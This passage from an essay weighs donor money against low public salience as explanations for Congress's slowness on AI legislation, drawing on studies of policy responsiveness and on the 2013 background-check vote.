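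*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, drops the model and counts how often each group got the outcome it wanted. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90%. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. That is a small advantage for the rich, and far from the middle having no influence. But a simple count gives a minor regulation the same weight as a huge tax cut, so it could miss an advantage on the issues the rich care about most.

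None of these studies tests what Sanders wrote about billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, far less than a billionaire's. The finding on business groups is closer to his claim, and the replies mostly don't challenge it. The data end in 2002, before super PACs and most of today's AI companies existed.

Another result from Gilens and Page may fit AI best. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. American government is slow, bills can be blocked at many points, and large majorities often don't get what they want, even on subjects where no wealthy industry is involved. By that standard, seven months without an AI law after a post citing large majorities is ordinary. To argue that AI billionaires caused the delay, someone would have to show that AI bills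 did worse than other popular ideas.

### How legislators can ignore a large majority

Large majorities often lose because most of the people in them don't choose candidates based on the issue. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, and 80% want AI rules. If one supporter in 200 would switch their vote over the issue, the representative gains 1,200 votes by backing a bill. If one opponent in 20 would switch, perhaps because they work or invest in the industry, the representative loses 3,000. In this invented example, a representative who made the calculation would oppose the bill, even without any donations.

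In April 2013, for example, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favored background checks for all gun buyers, but a bipartisan Senate proposal to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer but much more likely to base their vote on the issue.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 state policies and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Policy matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention. AI's low rank in Blue Rose Research's March slides gave Congress reason to think it could wait.

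Low salience, unlike the money explanation, also explains why governments moved faster on data centers than on AI safety. People who live near a data center can see it and blame it for their electric bills, while a law requiring safety tests protects people from a harm that most of them haven't experienced. The electricity legislation that passed the House was weak, but it dealt with the part of AI that voters were most likely to bring up with their representative.

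Both explanations can be true. Money probably has the most influence when few people are watching, because a member of Congress can please a donor without angering voters. An industry that wants to be left alone benefits when voters rank its issue low, and a super PAC can help keep it there by running ads about immigration or taxes instead of AI. Sanders's remedy of electing candidates who will stand up to the industry makes sense under either explanation, but only if enough people vote based on AI.

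Recorded votes on a real safety bill would be a better test, because researchers could compare each member's vote with the donations they received, their party and opinion in their district. Cruz's objection in September meant that no senator had to cast such a vote. The Congress that takes office in January will have more Democrats, but it will face the same president and the same 60-vote rule in the Senate.
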